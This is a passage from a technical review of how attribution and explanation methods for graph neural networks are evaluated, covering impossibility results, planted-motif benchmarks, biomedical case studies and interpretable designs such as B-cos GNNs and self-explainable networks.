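Even without noise or unfamiliar graphs, some questions have no answer in the scores. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete. They are also linear in the sense that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such scores can be no better than guessing when someone wants to know how the output responds to changes near the actual input. The theorem has two further assumptions:

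- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range of interest. A baseline of zero usually does.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough. Whatever the output does near the input, the class must include networks that behave this way there and continue elsewhere in two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

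Suppose a user wants to tell two behaviours apart, for example whether a stronger ladder would raise or lower the output. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of recognising each behaviour correctly, taken for the least favourable network. For any rule that uses only the scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves one half for each, so it already reaches this limit.

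Two networks with a single concept show why. The first outputs $y = x$. The second network's output rises steeply to 2 when the concept is at half strength and then falls.

| Strength of the concept | 0 | 0.5 | 1 (actual) | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Second network | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |

With a baseline of zero, the output of both networks rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 in each. Yet strengthening the concept raises the output of the first network and lowers that of the second. The plain gradient is 1 in the first and −2 in the second, which correctly indicates the direction of each change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always does this for small enough changes, provided it exists.

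Complete scores can still be useful despite the theorem. In both networks, the score of 1 is exactly the effect of removing the concept, which may be what the user wanted to know. The theorem also covers the worst case among all possible networks, and the scores might be more reliable for trained ones. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, performed close to random guessing. Gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images, where each feature was one pixel, no method did much better than chance. Concept graphs have far fewer parts than an image has pixels, so the image results may be too pessimistic for them.

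A relation that is either present or absent cannot vary continuously, so the theorem does not cover it. Complete scores can still be ambiguous in such cases, because two concepts get the same Shapley values whether the class requires both or either one is enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. This takes little computation in a small concept graph. To test whether a fire engine's classification depends on the height of its ladder, a researcher can change that coordinate in twenty small steps and compare the GNN's output at each step. If the GNN is a surrogate, the researcher also has to run the original classifier on images altered in the same way.

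## Comparing the scores with known answers and expert judgement

Deletion tests compare an explanation with the network's behaviour. Researchers can also compare it with a known answer, either one they built into the data or one that experts agree on. This makes the scores easy to mark as right or wrong, but the comparison measures faithfulness only if the network relies on the nodes and edges in that answer.

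### Planted motifs

In a planted-motif test, researchers generate random graphs and attach to each a small pattern, the motif, which alone determines the label. They train a GNN on these graphs, run an explainer, and check whether the top-scored nodes or edges belong to the motif. In BA2Motif, a widely used dataset, the motif is a ring of five nodes in one class and a "house", the same ring with one extra edge across it, in the other. The usual measure is the AUC, which is 1 if every motif node ranks above every other node.

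*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) compared eight explainers in this way and found that they failed when the motif was large. In a concept graph, almost any motif is large relative to the whole graph. If three of four concepts determine the label, a random ranking places those three highest one time in four. A planted test on concept graphs would therefore need many images and a random control.

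Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, object to the whole approach. The motif determines the label in the data, but a network can reach the right label by another route. A faithful explanation will then describe that other route and get a bad mark. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for comparing explainers, counts five pitfalls in their critique of the usual synthetic datasets. Khan and Mobaraki (2023) name four of them, which are bias, redundant evidence, a weak GNN and a misaligned architecture. The remaining one is a motif that trivial baselines can find. A small example shows how each pitfall works:

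- Bias: a network might detect houses and answer "ring" by default when it finds none. Deleting the ring would change nothing, so a faithful explainer would give it a score of zero, and the test would count that as a failure.
- Redundant evidence: three of the house's five nodes might be enough for the network. An explainer that gives those three a score of 1 and every other node 0 describes the network correctly, but its AUC is only 0.8, because the other two motif nodes tie with the background.
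- Trivial answers: if the task is to label single nodes and the motif always surrounds the labelled node, an explainer can succeed by picking the nearest nodes. In *GraphFramEx*, the best method on synthetic data was personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk from the labelled node visits them and makes no use of the trained network.
- A weak GNN: a network that is right 80% of the time has not fully learned the rule. A faithful explanation of its mistakes, and perhaps of some correct answers, would point to something other than the motif.
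- A misaligned architecture: suppose the label depends on the number of wheels. A GNN that only averages cannot count identical wheels, so it has to use something that goes with the number, such as a long chassis. A faithful explanation would highlight the chassis.

Faber and colleagues built three new benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation, to avoid these problems.

### Two rules for the same labels

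Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a second way to tell the classes apart in three of the four planted-motif datasets they examined, including BA2Motif. In BA2Motif, the extra edge in a house raises the average number of edges per node from 2 to 2.08, so a network can separate the classes perfectly using this average, without recognising a house.

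They trained three kinds of network, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. Two were ordinary trained GNNs, GIN and GraphConv. The third, a graph echo state network (GESN), leaves its message-passing weights at their initial values. The researchers then compared the explanations with two possible answers, the planted motif and the nodes with more than three edges, which raise the average. They used integrated gradients and class activation mapping (CAM), which divides the class score among the nodes. These are the AUCs on BA2Motif:

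| Network | Integrated gradients, motif | Integrated gradients, well-connected nodes | CAM, motif | CAM, well-connected nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GraphConv | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |

If GESN measures connectedness, integrated gradients explained it perfectly, but someone who knew only about the planted motif would conclude that the method works on GIN and partly fails on GESN.

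Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the second rule and that GIN and GraphConv learned the planted one. The evidence is consistent for GESN but less clear for the other two. On BA2Motif, both explainers' scores for GraphConv match the well-connected nodes better than the motif. On the other two datasets, CAM suggests that GIN and GraphConv use the motif, while integrated gradients suggests that they use connectedness. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute this conflict to computing gradients for nodes whose input features carry no information. Using explainers to find out which rule a network learned is also somewhat circular, because the reliability of explainers is the open question. A direct check would be to add an edge far from the ring and see whether the prediction changes to "house".

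### Checking that the network uses the motif

Researchers who still use planted answers reply that some datasets have been checked for this problem. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* relies mainly on AUC against known answers. It cites a check that the answers in its four datasets, BA2Motif and three sets of molecules, match the reasoning of self-interpretable GNNs, which select part of the graph and predict from that part. The paper calls this check independent, but three of its four authors also wrote the cited work. The check also covers only one type of network, and BA2Motif is one of the datasets in which Fontanesi and colleagues found a second rule. Checking the dataset alone cannot settle whether the known answer applies, so researchers have to check each trained network.

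*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports that, on three datasets with known answers, the explainers that matched those answers better also tended to do better on tests of necessity and sufficiency. These tests run the network itself, so the agreement suggests that the networks did use the known parts. But the correlation is between explainers' average results, so it can't show that any particular explanation is right.

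Matuszek and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by setting the weights of their molecule networks by hand, so they know the rule each network follows. A compromise for concept graphs would be to train a network on data with planted concepts, confirm by deletion that it needs those concepts and nothing else, and only then score the explainers.

### Genes in a protein network

Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, used both planted answers and expert knowledge. Their nodes are genes, their edges are associations between the corresponding proteins, and each node's feature is how active its gene is, known as its expression. They compared plain gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and GNNExplainer on four planted signals:

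- a single gene whose expression is above or below zero
- a hub, which is one moderately active gene surrounded by more active neighbours
- a pathway, in which a whole group of genes is more active
- a cascade, in which activity increases from the first gene to the last.

The first row of the table shows how often the method ranked the right gene first. The other rows show the share of the total absolute score that fell on the planted genes.

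| Planted signal | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gene | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Hub | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

Plain gradients were best at finding a single gene, while integrated gradients and relevance propagation were clearly better at recovering signals spread over several genes. In the pathway task, GNNExplainer always ranked a planted gene first but spread half of its score over the background. Higgins and colleagues suggest that it finds a set of genes large enough to preserve the prediction rather than the full pathway, which is consistent with how its masks are trained.

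They also argue that the differences must come from the explainers, because the networks classified every test graph correctly. Perfect accuracy rules out a weak GNN, but the graphs may still contain redundant evidence. A network could recognise an active pathway from three of its genes, and a faithful explainer would then score lower for leaving out the others.

The pattern may also arise because integrated gradients and relevance propagation, given their formulas, tend to favour genes with high expression. The planted genes in hubs, pathways and cascades are the highly expressed ones. In the single-gene task, the important gene can have an expression close to zero, which would lower its score if the baseline is zero. Ranking genes by expression alone would have shown how much of the advantage comes from the input rather than from the network.

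A separate experiment compared four rules for relevance propagation. On hubs, pathways and cascades, the two rules that handle positive and negative contributions separately ranked a planted gene first in only about 60% to 64% of cases, while the other two always did. One of the two weaker rules was the $z^+$ rule, the type that Jaume and colleagues chose for their cell graphs. On single genes, no rule succeeded more than a third of the time, compared with 70% for relevance propagation in the main experiment. The networks in this comparison were only about 80% accurate on the single-gene task, so the low scores may be due more to the networks than to the rules.

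### Breast cancer data

Higgins and colleagues then trained a cancer classifier on gene expression from 1,222 breast cancer samples, and it reached a balanced validation accuracy of 89.7%. No one knows which genes this classifier should rely on, so they checked whether the scores concentrate around four well-known cancer genes (TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC). Enrichment measures how strongly the scores concentrate on one of these genes and its direct neighbours, and AUC measures how well the explainer ranks that gene and its neighbours above all other genes.

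| Method | Enrichment | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4.4 to 11.2 | about 0.3 |
| Relevance propagation | 1.6 to 2.9 | about 0.4 |
| Gradient | about 2 | about 0.6 |
| GNNExplainer | below 0.3 | about 0.4 |

Higgins and colleagues describe a trade-off between local concentration and global ranking. But only plain gradients had an AUC above 0.5, the value expected from guessing, so only they ranked the genes around the hubs above the rest more often than not. Integrated gradients can have the highest enrichment and the lowest AUC because it gives a few neighbours very high scores and most of them scores near zero.

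They also report that scores are low at the cancer gene itself, highest among its direct neighbours and lower further away, a pattern they compare to the eye of a storm. The pattern is clear for integrated gradients, but for relevance propagation around BRCA1 the reported score is higher two steps away than one step away. Integrated gradients also gives all four central genes a score of exactly zero, although plain gradients gives ESR1 and TP53 high scores. One possible cause is that these genes' input values equal the baseline, in which case their low scores would come from how the data were prepared rather than from the biology of cancer.

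Higgins and colleagues combined the explainers into a consensus ranking, which put the four genes near the top. This is evidence that the ranking is plausible, but not that the classifier relies on those genes, because it could distinguish cancer samples without using TP53 at all. They treat the highlighted genes as hypotheses that need further validation, and the data support no stronger claim.

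### Measured concepts in cell graphs

Asking pathologists to judge every explanation is slow, expensive and subjective, so in 2021 Jaume and colleagues looked for another way to use their knowledge. In their graphs of breast tissue, edges join each cell nucleus to up to five of its nearest neighbours within 50 pixels. A three-layer GNN classifies the tissue by cancer subtype. They compared four explainers: relevance propagation, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ (a variant that takes more account of location) and a version of GNNExplainer that masks nodes instead of edges.

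The idea behind their measure is that a good explainer should highlight nuclei whose visible properties differ between the classes. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each nucleus, a program measures attributes that pathologists use. The concept of nuclear shape, for example, consists of perimeter, roughness, eccentricity and circularity.
2. It selects the $k$ nuclei with the highest scores in each graph and collects their attributes separately for each subtype.
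3. For each pair of subtypes, it calculates the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the selected nuclei have sizes 4, 5 and 6 in one subtype and 7, 8 and 9 in the other, the distance is 3.
4. It averages the distances over the attributes of a concept and combines the results for several values of $k$ into one separability score.
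5. It reports the highest separability of any concept, the average over all concepts, and the correlation with a table of how relevant pathologists consider each concept for that pair.

Jaume and colleagues report that expert pathologists validated their findings. Their measure has an advantage over a general opinion survey because it shows which property of the highlighted nuclei makes an explanation look sensible.

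The separability score still measures plausibility. An explainer could score highly without examining how the network works, by highlighting large nuclei whenever the network predicts cancer and small ones whenever it predicts benign tissue. If a network classifies tissue by how the cells are arranged, a faithful explanation could highlight nuclei of ordinary size and shape and get a low score. Jaume and colleagues acknowledge that the score reflects both the model and the explainer, so either could cause a low value. Their explanations highlight nodes rather than edges, because the edges come from a distance rule and mean less to a pathologist, so the method does not test relations.

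### Five doctors and the fetal ultrasound explanations

Wang and colleagues asked five doctors to compare explanations of a fetal ultrasound classifier. They randomly selected 100 images from each class of their data and showed each image next to a Grad-CAM heatmap, a heatmap from a newer method called CAMERAS, and their own concept-graph explanation. They asked the doctors to imagine being on a team that was testing the classifier in a clinic and wanted to know when it was unreliable. All five considered the concept-graph explanations more clinically useful, and they agreed that explanations would increase users' trust in the classifier.

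The preference is probably real. If each doctor had picked one of the three methods at random, there would have been a 1 in 243 chance of all five picking the concept graph. But the doctors saw only the image and the explanations, not what the network had computed, so they could judge plausibility, which here means whether the spine and the stomach bubble are sensible things to look at. Wang and colleagues had used medical knowledge to choose these structures before they trained the GNN, so the right anatomy would have appeared in the picture even with random scores. Showing the doctors some explanations with shuffled scores would have shown whether the scores affected their preference.

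The imagined task also suggests a better measurement, in which the doctors would have marked the images they expected the classifier to get wrong, once with the explanation and once without it. The second hospital's images would have suited this test because the GNN misclassified some of them. Without such a test, the increase in trust is a reason for caution, because a convincing explanation of a wrong answer could make a doctor less likely to question it.

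### Correcting a network through its concept graph

An expert can also act on an explanation instead of rating it. In one experiment, He and colleagues let a person edit the concept graphs of three aircraft carrier classes and distilled the result back into the image classifier. They used the original classifier as a second teacher for the other 27 classes so that the edits would not disturb them. Average accuracy on those 27 classes barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%.

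| Class | Edit | Original | Same procedure without edits | With edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 001 | Background patch replaced with the ship's island, one relation removed | 69% | 69% | 74% |
| Type 002 | One relation removed, another added in both directions | 71% | 70% | 76% |
| Admiral Kuznetsov | Deck edge replaced with the hull number | 59% | 58% | 66% |

Each gain is only four or five of the 70 test images per class. An accuracy of 70% measured on that many images has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so no gain is convincing on its own. All three classes improved, which strengthens the evidence, and comparing the two networks on the same images is more precise than this standard error suggests. He and colleagues don't report how many images changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, or whether the gains recur with other random seeds.

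Only the Type 002 edit changed relations alone, so the evidence that correcting relations helps comes from one class and about four images.

Even a large and reliable gain would not show that the original explanation was faithful. Suppose the classifier confused the carriers because of the colour of the sea, but the explanation wrongly attributed this to the deck edge. Replacing the deck edge with the hull number could still raise accuracy, because a hull number identifies an individual ship. A failed correction would not show that the explanation was wrong either, because the distillation could have failed to pass the edit on to the classifier.

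The person may not have needed the contribution scores either. He et al. advise replacing a concept if it shows background or occurs in many classes, which anyone can see from the patches. They also advise deleting a relation if it does not match human understanding. This treats an implausible relation as a mistake, although the network may actually use it, and using it may even be correct.

A stricter experiment would use the scores to make a prediction before anyone edits the graph. If the background patch causes errors for Type 001, the errors should occur mostly in images where that patch has a strongly negative score, and covering it in those images should change the original classifier's answer. The person could then make an edit that seems equally helpful to a concept that the explanation does not identify as a cause of errors. If accuracy rose just as much, the benefit would come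 from the person's knowledge of ships, not from the explanation.

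## Using a network designed so that its contributions can be read

Most of the problems with contribution scores arise because researchers compute them after training, on a network not designed to be explained. A surrogate may reach its predictions differently from the classifier it copies, and gradients, masks and removal can give different scores for the same network. Someone who has to train a network anyway could choose one that calculates its output from readable contributions. A network described as interpretable may not do this. Hossain and colleagues call G-CBM intrinsically interpretable but rank its concepts by gradients. Three designs from 2026 build readable contributions into the calculation.

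### Clusters of node vectors

GCExplainer, which Magister, Liò and two colleagues introduced in 2021, was still a post-hoc method. A trained GNN tends to give similar vectors to nodes with similar surroundings, so GCExplainer clusters these vectors and treats each cluster as a concept. A person then works out what the concept is by looking at the neighbourhoods of its nodes.

Magister and Liò now object that such clusters show the result of message passing but not how it came about. If the ladder node of a fire engine falls into a cluster that someone names "ladder above wheel", we know the network has combined the two concepts, but not which message did so or how much it mattered for the class. The clusters also stop being useful at the readout, where the network averages the vectors of all nodes and predicts the class of the whole graph from that average. Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues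 (2026) report in *Subgraph Concept Networks* that neither GCExplainer nor its successor found meaningful structure after this averaging. Their own network sorts the nodes into overlapping subgraphs, computes an importance score for each subgraph and predicts the class from those scores.

### The graph concept bottleneck layer

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer*, make the last step of the network readable. Their concepts are small patterns in a graph, each consisting of a node's label, the labels of its neighbours and, for larger patterns, the labels of their neighbours. Before training, a program collects all the patterns in the dataset and keeps the $M$ patterns whose frequency is most informative about the class. It then gives every graph a target score for each pattern. In the simpler version, this is the pattern's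 count divided by the length of the graph's vector of counts, so a graph with 3 copies of one pattern and 4 of another gets targets of 0.6 and 0.8. A GNN, $\Phi$, learns to predict these targets, and a linear layer turns its predictions into class scores:

$$\hat{\mathbf{c}} = \Phi(G), \qquad \hat{y}_k = \sum_{m=1}^{M} W_{km}\,\hat{c}_m$$

Concept $m$ contributes $W_{km}\hat{c}_m$ to the score for class $k$, and these contributions add up to the score, apart from any constant in the linear layer. A second version replaces the counts with vectors from a language model that treats patterns as words and graphs as sentences.

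Niu and colleagues tested the layer on ten datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks. On all ten, the second version was more accurate than GIN, the ordinary GNN it builds on, by 0.6 to 11.1 percentage points. Making the contributions readable therefore did not visibly reduce accuracy.

But the contributions are exact only from the concept scores onwards. The way $\Phi$ computes those scores is as opaque as in any other GNN, and a score may not measure the concept it is named after. $\Phi$ is trained both to match the targets and to help the linear layer predict the class, so the score for "purine ring" could rise in molecules without such a ring if that improved the classification. When Niu and colleagues replaced the selected concepts with random ones, accuracy on four datasets fell by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. Random concepts may be almost as informative as the selected ones, but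 the scores may also carry information about the class that is unrelated to their concepts. Deleting the ring from a molecule and checking whether the "purine ring" score falls would help to decide between these explanations.

Their main quantitative test of the explanations can't settle this question because it doesn't involve the trained network. On two sets of molecules with known answers, the explanations reached AUCs of 0.912 and 0.836, compared with 0.805 and 0.753 for the best competing method. But each explanation consisted of the atoms in the two most informative patterns, which the program had chosen from the data and the labels, so an untrained network would have got the same result.

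Niu and colleagues also edited the weights of two concepts in a trained network that classifies molecules by whether they inhibit a certain enzyme.

| Edited concept | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|
| Purine ring | 11 | 6 |
| Pteridine ring | 8 | 5 |
| Both | 15 | 8 |

They write that the joint edit outperformed the sum of the individual edits, and they take this as a sign that the concepts work together. But 15 is less than 11 + 8, and the net gain of 7 is less than 5 + 3. The edits do confirm that predictions depend on the weights of the last layer, but this already follows from the equation.

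VRX's concept graphs would need a different set of patterns, because they have the same named nodes and edges for every image and each pattern would occur equally often in every graph. Each concept's detection strength and measurements such as the height of the ladder above the wheel could replace the counts. The linear layer would then give relations a contribution too.

### The Concept Graph Convolution

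Magister and Liò bring concepts into message passing. Each node $i$ in their Concept Graph Convolution (CGC) has an ordinary vector $\mathbf{u}_i$ and a concept vector $\mathbf{q}_i$, whose entries give the degree to which the node belongs to each concept. As in GCExplainer, the concepts are groups that emerge during training, and a person has to interpret them afterwards. One layer computes

$$\mathbf{z}_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\big[(1-\eta)\,\mathbf{u}_i + \eta\,\mathbf{q}_i\big]W + \mathbf{b}, \qquad w_{ij} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde{A}_{ij} + \gamma\,\alpha_{ij},$$

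and then applies a scaled softmax to $\mathbf{z}_j$ to get the node's new concept vector. $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ is a fixed weight that depends only on the graph's structure, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is an attention coefficient that the layer computes from the concept vectors. The network learns $\eta$, the share of the concept vectors in each message, and $\gamma$, the share of attention in each edge weight. A pure version omits $\mathbf{u}_i$ altogether.

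This design lets a researcher inspect the concepts after every layer, not just the last, but it doesn't produce contribution scores. A concept vector still passes through a trained matrix, a softmax and further layers before it affects the class, so measuring how much the ladder contributed would again require an attribution method.

Magister and Liò used five synthetic datasets in which the network labels nodes, four synthetic datasets in which it labels graphs, and two real datasets of molecules and online discussions. The table compares percentage accuracies on six of the eleven datasets.

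| Dataset | CGC | Pure CGC | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Community | 69.6 | 82.7 | 70.6 |
| Tree-Grid | 99.4 | 99.2 | 86.0 |
| Grid | 99.2 | 97.9 | 87.6 |
| Grid-House | 55.4 | 55.5 | 63.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 77.4 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| Reddit-Binary | 87.6 | 84.8 | 73.0 |

CGC did better than GCN on eight of the eleven datasets. The paper claims a win on every synthetic dataset, but its results show GCN ahead on three of them, once by only 0.1 points. Magister and Liò also modified the GCN in this comparison, adding a softmax so that they could extract concepts from it.

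Their main quantitative evidence for the explanations is "concept completeness", the accuracy with which a decision tree can predict the label from the concepts. It does not measure whether contributions add up to the output. At the last layer, CGC scored 71.7% on the molecules and GCN 72.5%. A high value shows that the concepts contain enough information for the task, but the network might still base its decision on something else. The main experiments include no removal test.

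One of their examples shows that a readable part of a network may reveal little. A node at the bottom of a house-shaped pattern gives attention scores of 0.48 and 0.34 to two neighbours in the house and 0.18 to one outside it. Magister and Liò consider this sensible, but they advise interpreting the scores with care. Because $\gamma$ was only 0.10 in that layer, the difference between the highest and lowest scores changed the edge weight by just $0.10 \times (0.48 - 0.18) = 0.03$. All three neighbours also belonged to the same concept. Attention in this layer depends only on the concept vectors, so the different scores mean that the vectors must differ in ways the shared concept label doesn't show.

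In a fully connected graph of four concepts, the fixed weights would all be one quarter. With $\gamma = 0.10$, every edge weight would lie between 0.225 and 0.325, so the weights would hardly distinguish one relation from another.

### B-cos networks and exact contributions

Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, go furthest, because they make the whole calculation decomposable. They replace the usual combination of a linear layer and ReLU with units of the form

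$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,|c|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}(c) = |c|^{B-1}\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}.$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is a trained weight vector of length one, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between it and the input $\mathbf{x}$. The unit responds strongly only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, and a larger $B$ makes this requirement stricter. The right-hand side would be linear in $\mathbf{x}$ if the factor $|c|^{B-1}$ did not also depend on $\mathbf{x}$.

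Stacking such units and adding up messages preserves this form. For any particular graph, the whole network amounts to multiplying the initial node vectors by a single matrix, which depends on the graph. If $W^{*}_{i,k}$ is the entry of that matrix for feature $k$ of node $i$ and the class of interest, then

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i s_i, \qquad s_i = \sum_k W^{*}_{i,k}\,x_{i,k},$$

and $s_i$ is the contribution of node $i$. It refers to the node's initial vector, so message passing doesn't assign one concept's contribution to another. One forward and one backward pass are enough to compute all the contributions, which took about a millisecond per graph in the experiments, compared with 61 to 78 milliseconds for integrated gradients.

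Groß and colleagues compared the network at $B = 2$ with an ordinary GIN on six datasets, using the F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Content | Ordinary GIN | B-cos GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif | Planted motifs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | Molecules with a planted ring | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-75sp | Digits as graphs of image regions | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| PATTERN | Synthetic communities | 0.69 | 0.69 |
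| NCI1 | Molecules | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| MolHIV | Molecules | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The loss of 0.06 to 0.08 on the last two datasets is substantial. The gain on the digits may be smaller than it looks, because the ordinary network scores 0.89 or 0.90 on them elsewhere in the paper.

The relevant nodes are known for the first three datasets. Groß and colleagues selected as many top-scored nodes as there are relevant nodes, then divided the number of nodes that appear in both sets by the number that appear in at least one. B-cos scored 0.84, 0.96 and 0.91, while integrated gradients on an ordinary GIN scored 0.54, 0.83 and 0.63. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that this score measures plausibility, and argue that the B-cos contributions are faithful by construction. The comparison involves two different networks, so B-cos may have scored higher because its network relies more on the motif rather than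 because its explanations describe the network better.

### What an exact decomposition leaves open

The decomposition is exact, so the scores account for the whole output. They also come from the weights the network applied to the actual input, rather than from a surrogate that could compute the output differently. But they don't measure how the output would change if a concept were removed, because removing it also changes the matrix.

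A network with one B-cos unit can show this. The ladder has the vector $(1, 0)$ and the wheel has $(0, 1)$. The network adds the two vectors and passes the sum to a unit with $B = 2$ and weights $(1, 0)$.

| Concepts present | Ladder's contribution | Wheel's contribution | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder and wheel | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Ladder only | 1 | | 1 |
| Wheel only | | 0 | 0 |

The wheel's contribution is zero, yet removing the wheel raises the output from 0.71 to 1. With the wheel present, the sum $(1, 1)$ is at an angle to the unit's weights, which reduces the factor applied to the ladder. The scores are exact, but the zero does not mean that the wheel made no difference.

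Gradient times input also adds up exactly to the output in a ReLU network without constant terms, so an exact sum is not unique to this design. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU networks allow a similar rewriting. They base their case on alignment, meaning that a B-cos unit's weights show which inputs it responds to, whereas a ReLU network's weights generally have no such interpretation. This is a reasonable argument for preferring B-cos scores, but it concerns what the scores mean, which the exact sum doesn't prove.

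Zero is still the implicit baseline, so a node with a zero vector always contributes nothing. If a zero vector represents a missing ladder, the ladder's absence can't appear as evidence against "fire engine". Groß and colleagues deal with a related problem in the digit images by giving each region two brightness features, $s$ and $1 - s$, so that black regions also have a nonzero feature.

The most important limitation for concept graphs is that relations get no scores. The network adds an edge's features to the message, but the published method assigns contributions only to nodes. Because the edge features also pass through the network, the node scores alone presumably no longer sum to the output in such graphs. One possible solution is to turn each relation into its own node, with the positions as its features, but nobody seems to have tested this on concept graphs. The design also has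 to sum messages, so it can't use attention or averaging for now.

### Explanations that encode the answer

In a self-interpretable (or self-explainable) GNN, an extractor $e$ selects part of the graph as the explanation and a classifier $g$ sees only that part, so the prediction is $g(e(G))$. In 2026, Azzolin and colleagues showed how the explanation can be completely unrelated to the reasons for the prediction, even though this design seems to guarantee that it is faithful. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* had already warned that such explanations can be counter-intuitive, because they only have to let the network reproduce its prediction.

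In their main example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which don't affect the answer. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means yes and green means no. The predictions are perfect, but the explanation contains no red or blue nodes. A concept-graph network could do the same with parts that every vehicle has, for example by selecting the wheel for each fire engine and the bumper for each ambulance.

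Azzolin and colleagues prove that this solution achieves the best possible value of the training objective for five published designs. They then deliberately trained three designs to produce such explanations, including background regions for images of digits and punctuation marks for sentences. In 11 of 12 combinations of design and dataset, the explanations matched the intended ones with an F1 of at least 92%. Accuracy never fell by more than two points, and in some cases it rose.

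Common tests of faithfulness can miss the problem. Suppose a graph has three red nodes and two blue ones, so the extractor selects the green node as the explanation. Deleting the green node disrupts the prediction, which makes the node look necessary. Keeping only the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, so the extractor selects green again, which makes it look sufficient. Removing random edges changes nothing, because the extractor counts only nodes.

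Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation $R$ and searches through all the graphs between $R$ and the full graph $G$ for the largest change in prediction:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big)$$

$d$ measures the difference between two predictions. In the example, removing two red nodes leaves one red and two blue. The prediction changes although the green node is still there, so the explanation fails the test.

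To compare tests, they counted how many of the deliberately misleading explanations each one rejected. These are the percentages for SMGNN, a design that penalises large explanations:

| Test | Red and blue nodes | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the explanation | 20 | 58 | 5 | 44 |
| Keep only the explanation | 12 | 88 | 59 | 8 |
| Remove random edges outside it | 0 | 99 | 72 | 4 |
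| Replace the rest with another graph's | 0 | 99 | 99 | 14 |
| EST | 48 | 100 | 96 | 54 |

EST was the most reliable overall but still missed about half of the misleading explanations in two of the datasets. This is partly because each test was limited to 50 altered graphs per explanation. With more attempts, EST's rejection rate rose to about 65%. In a graph of four concepts, a one-concept explanation has only eight possible extensions if each concept keeps its relations, so a program could check them all.

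EST also has two weaknesses that more attempts would not fix. It may reject a faithful explanation because one of the altered graphs is unlike anything in the training data, and it accepts an explanation that contains irrelevant parts along with the relevant ones. For every sentence, one network returned the whole sentence as the explanation, and EST rejected none of these explanations.

Such misleading explanations also appeared without manipulation, although Azzolin and colleagues had chosen training settings that favour small explanations. On the digits, SMGNN highlighted background regions while classifying 87% of the images correctly, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. GSAT, another design, highlighted the digits, and EST rejected 2.4% of its explanations. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine whether the explanations are good.

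The concept bottleneck layer has a similar weakness, because $\Phi$ could encode the class in its concept scores. A B-cos network has no separate extractor, but a concept can still influence the output through the matrix without receiving any contribution, as the wheel does in the example above. Nobody has shown that the contributions in trained B-cos networks miss important evidence in this way, but a removal test could check for this directly.

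### A second run on the explanation

If an explanation contains everything the network relied on, running the network on the explanation alone should produce the same explanation. Self-explainable GNNs often fail this check, and *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* investigates the reason. These networks compute each edge's score from node vectors after message passing. Weakening or removing other edges changes those vectors, so an edge's score can change even though the edge is the same.

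In graphs with planted motifs, the scores changed mostly for edges outside the motif. The paper's hypothesis is that the network has learned a stable high or low score for some edges, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings. A stronger penalty on the size of the explanation made the scores of motif edges unstable too. At the strongest penalty, accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%.

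The paper uses this instability to correct the scores. If an edge scores $m^{(1)}$ in the first run and $m^{(2)}$ in the second, its corrected score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\,m^{(1)}\big),$$

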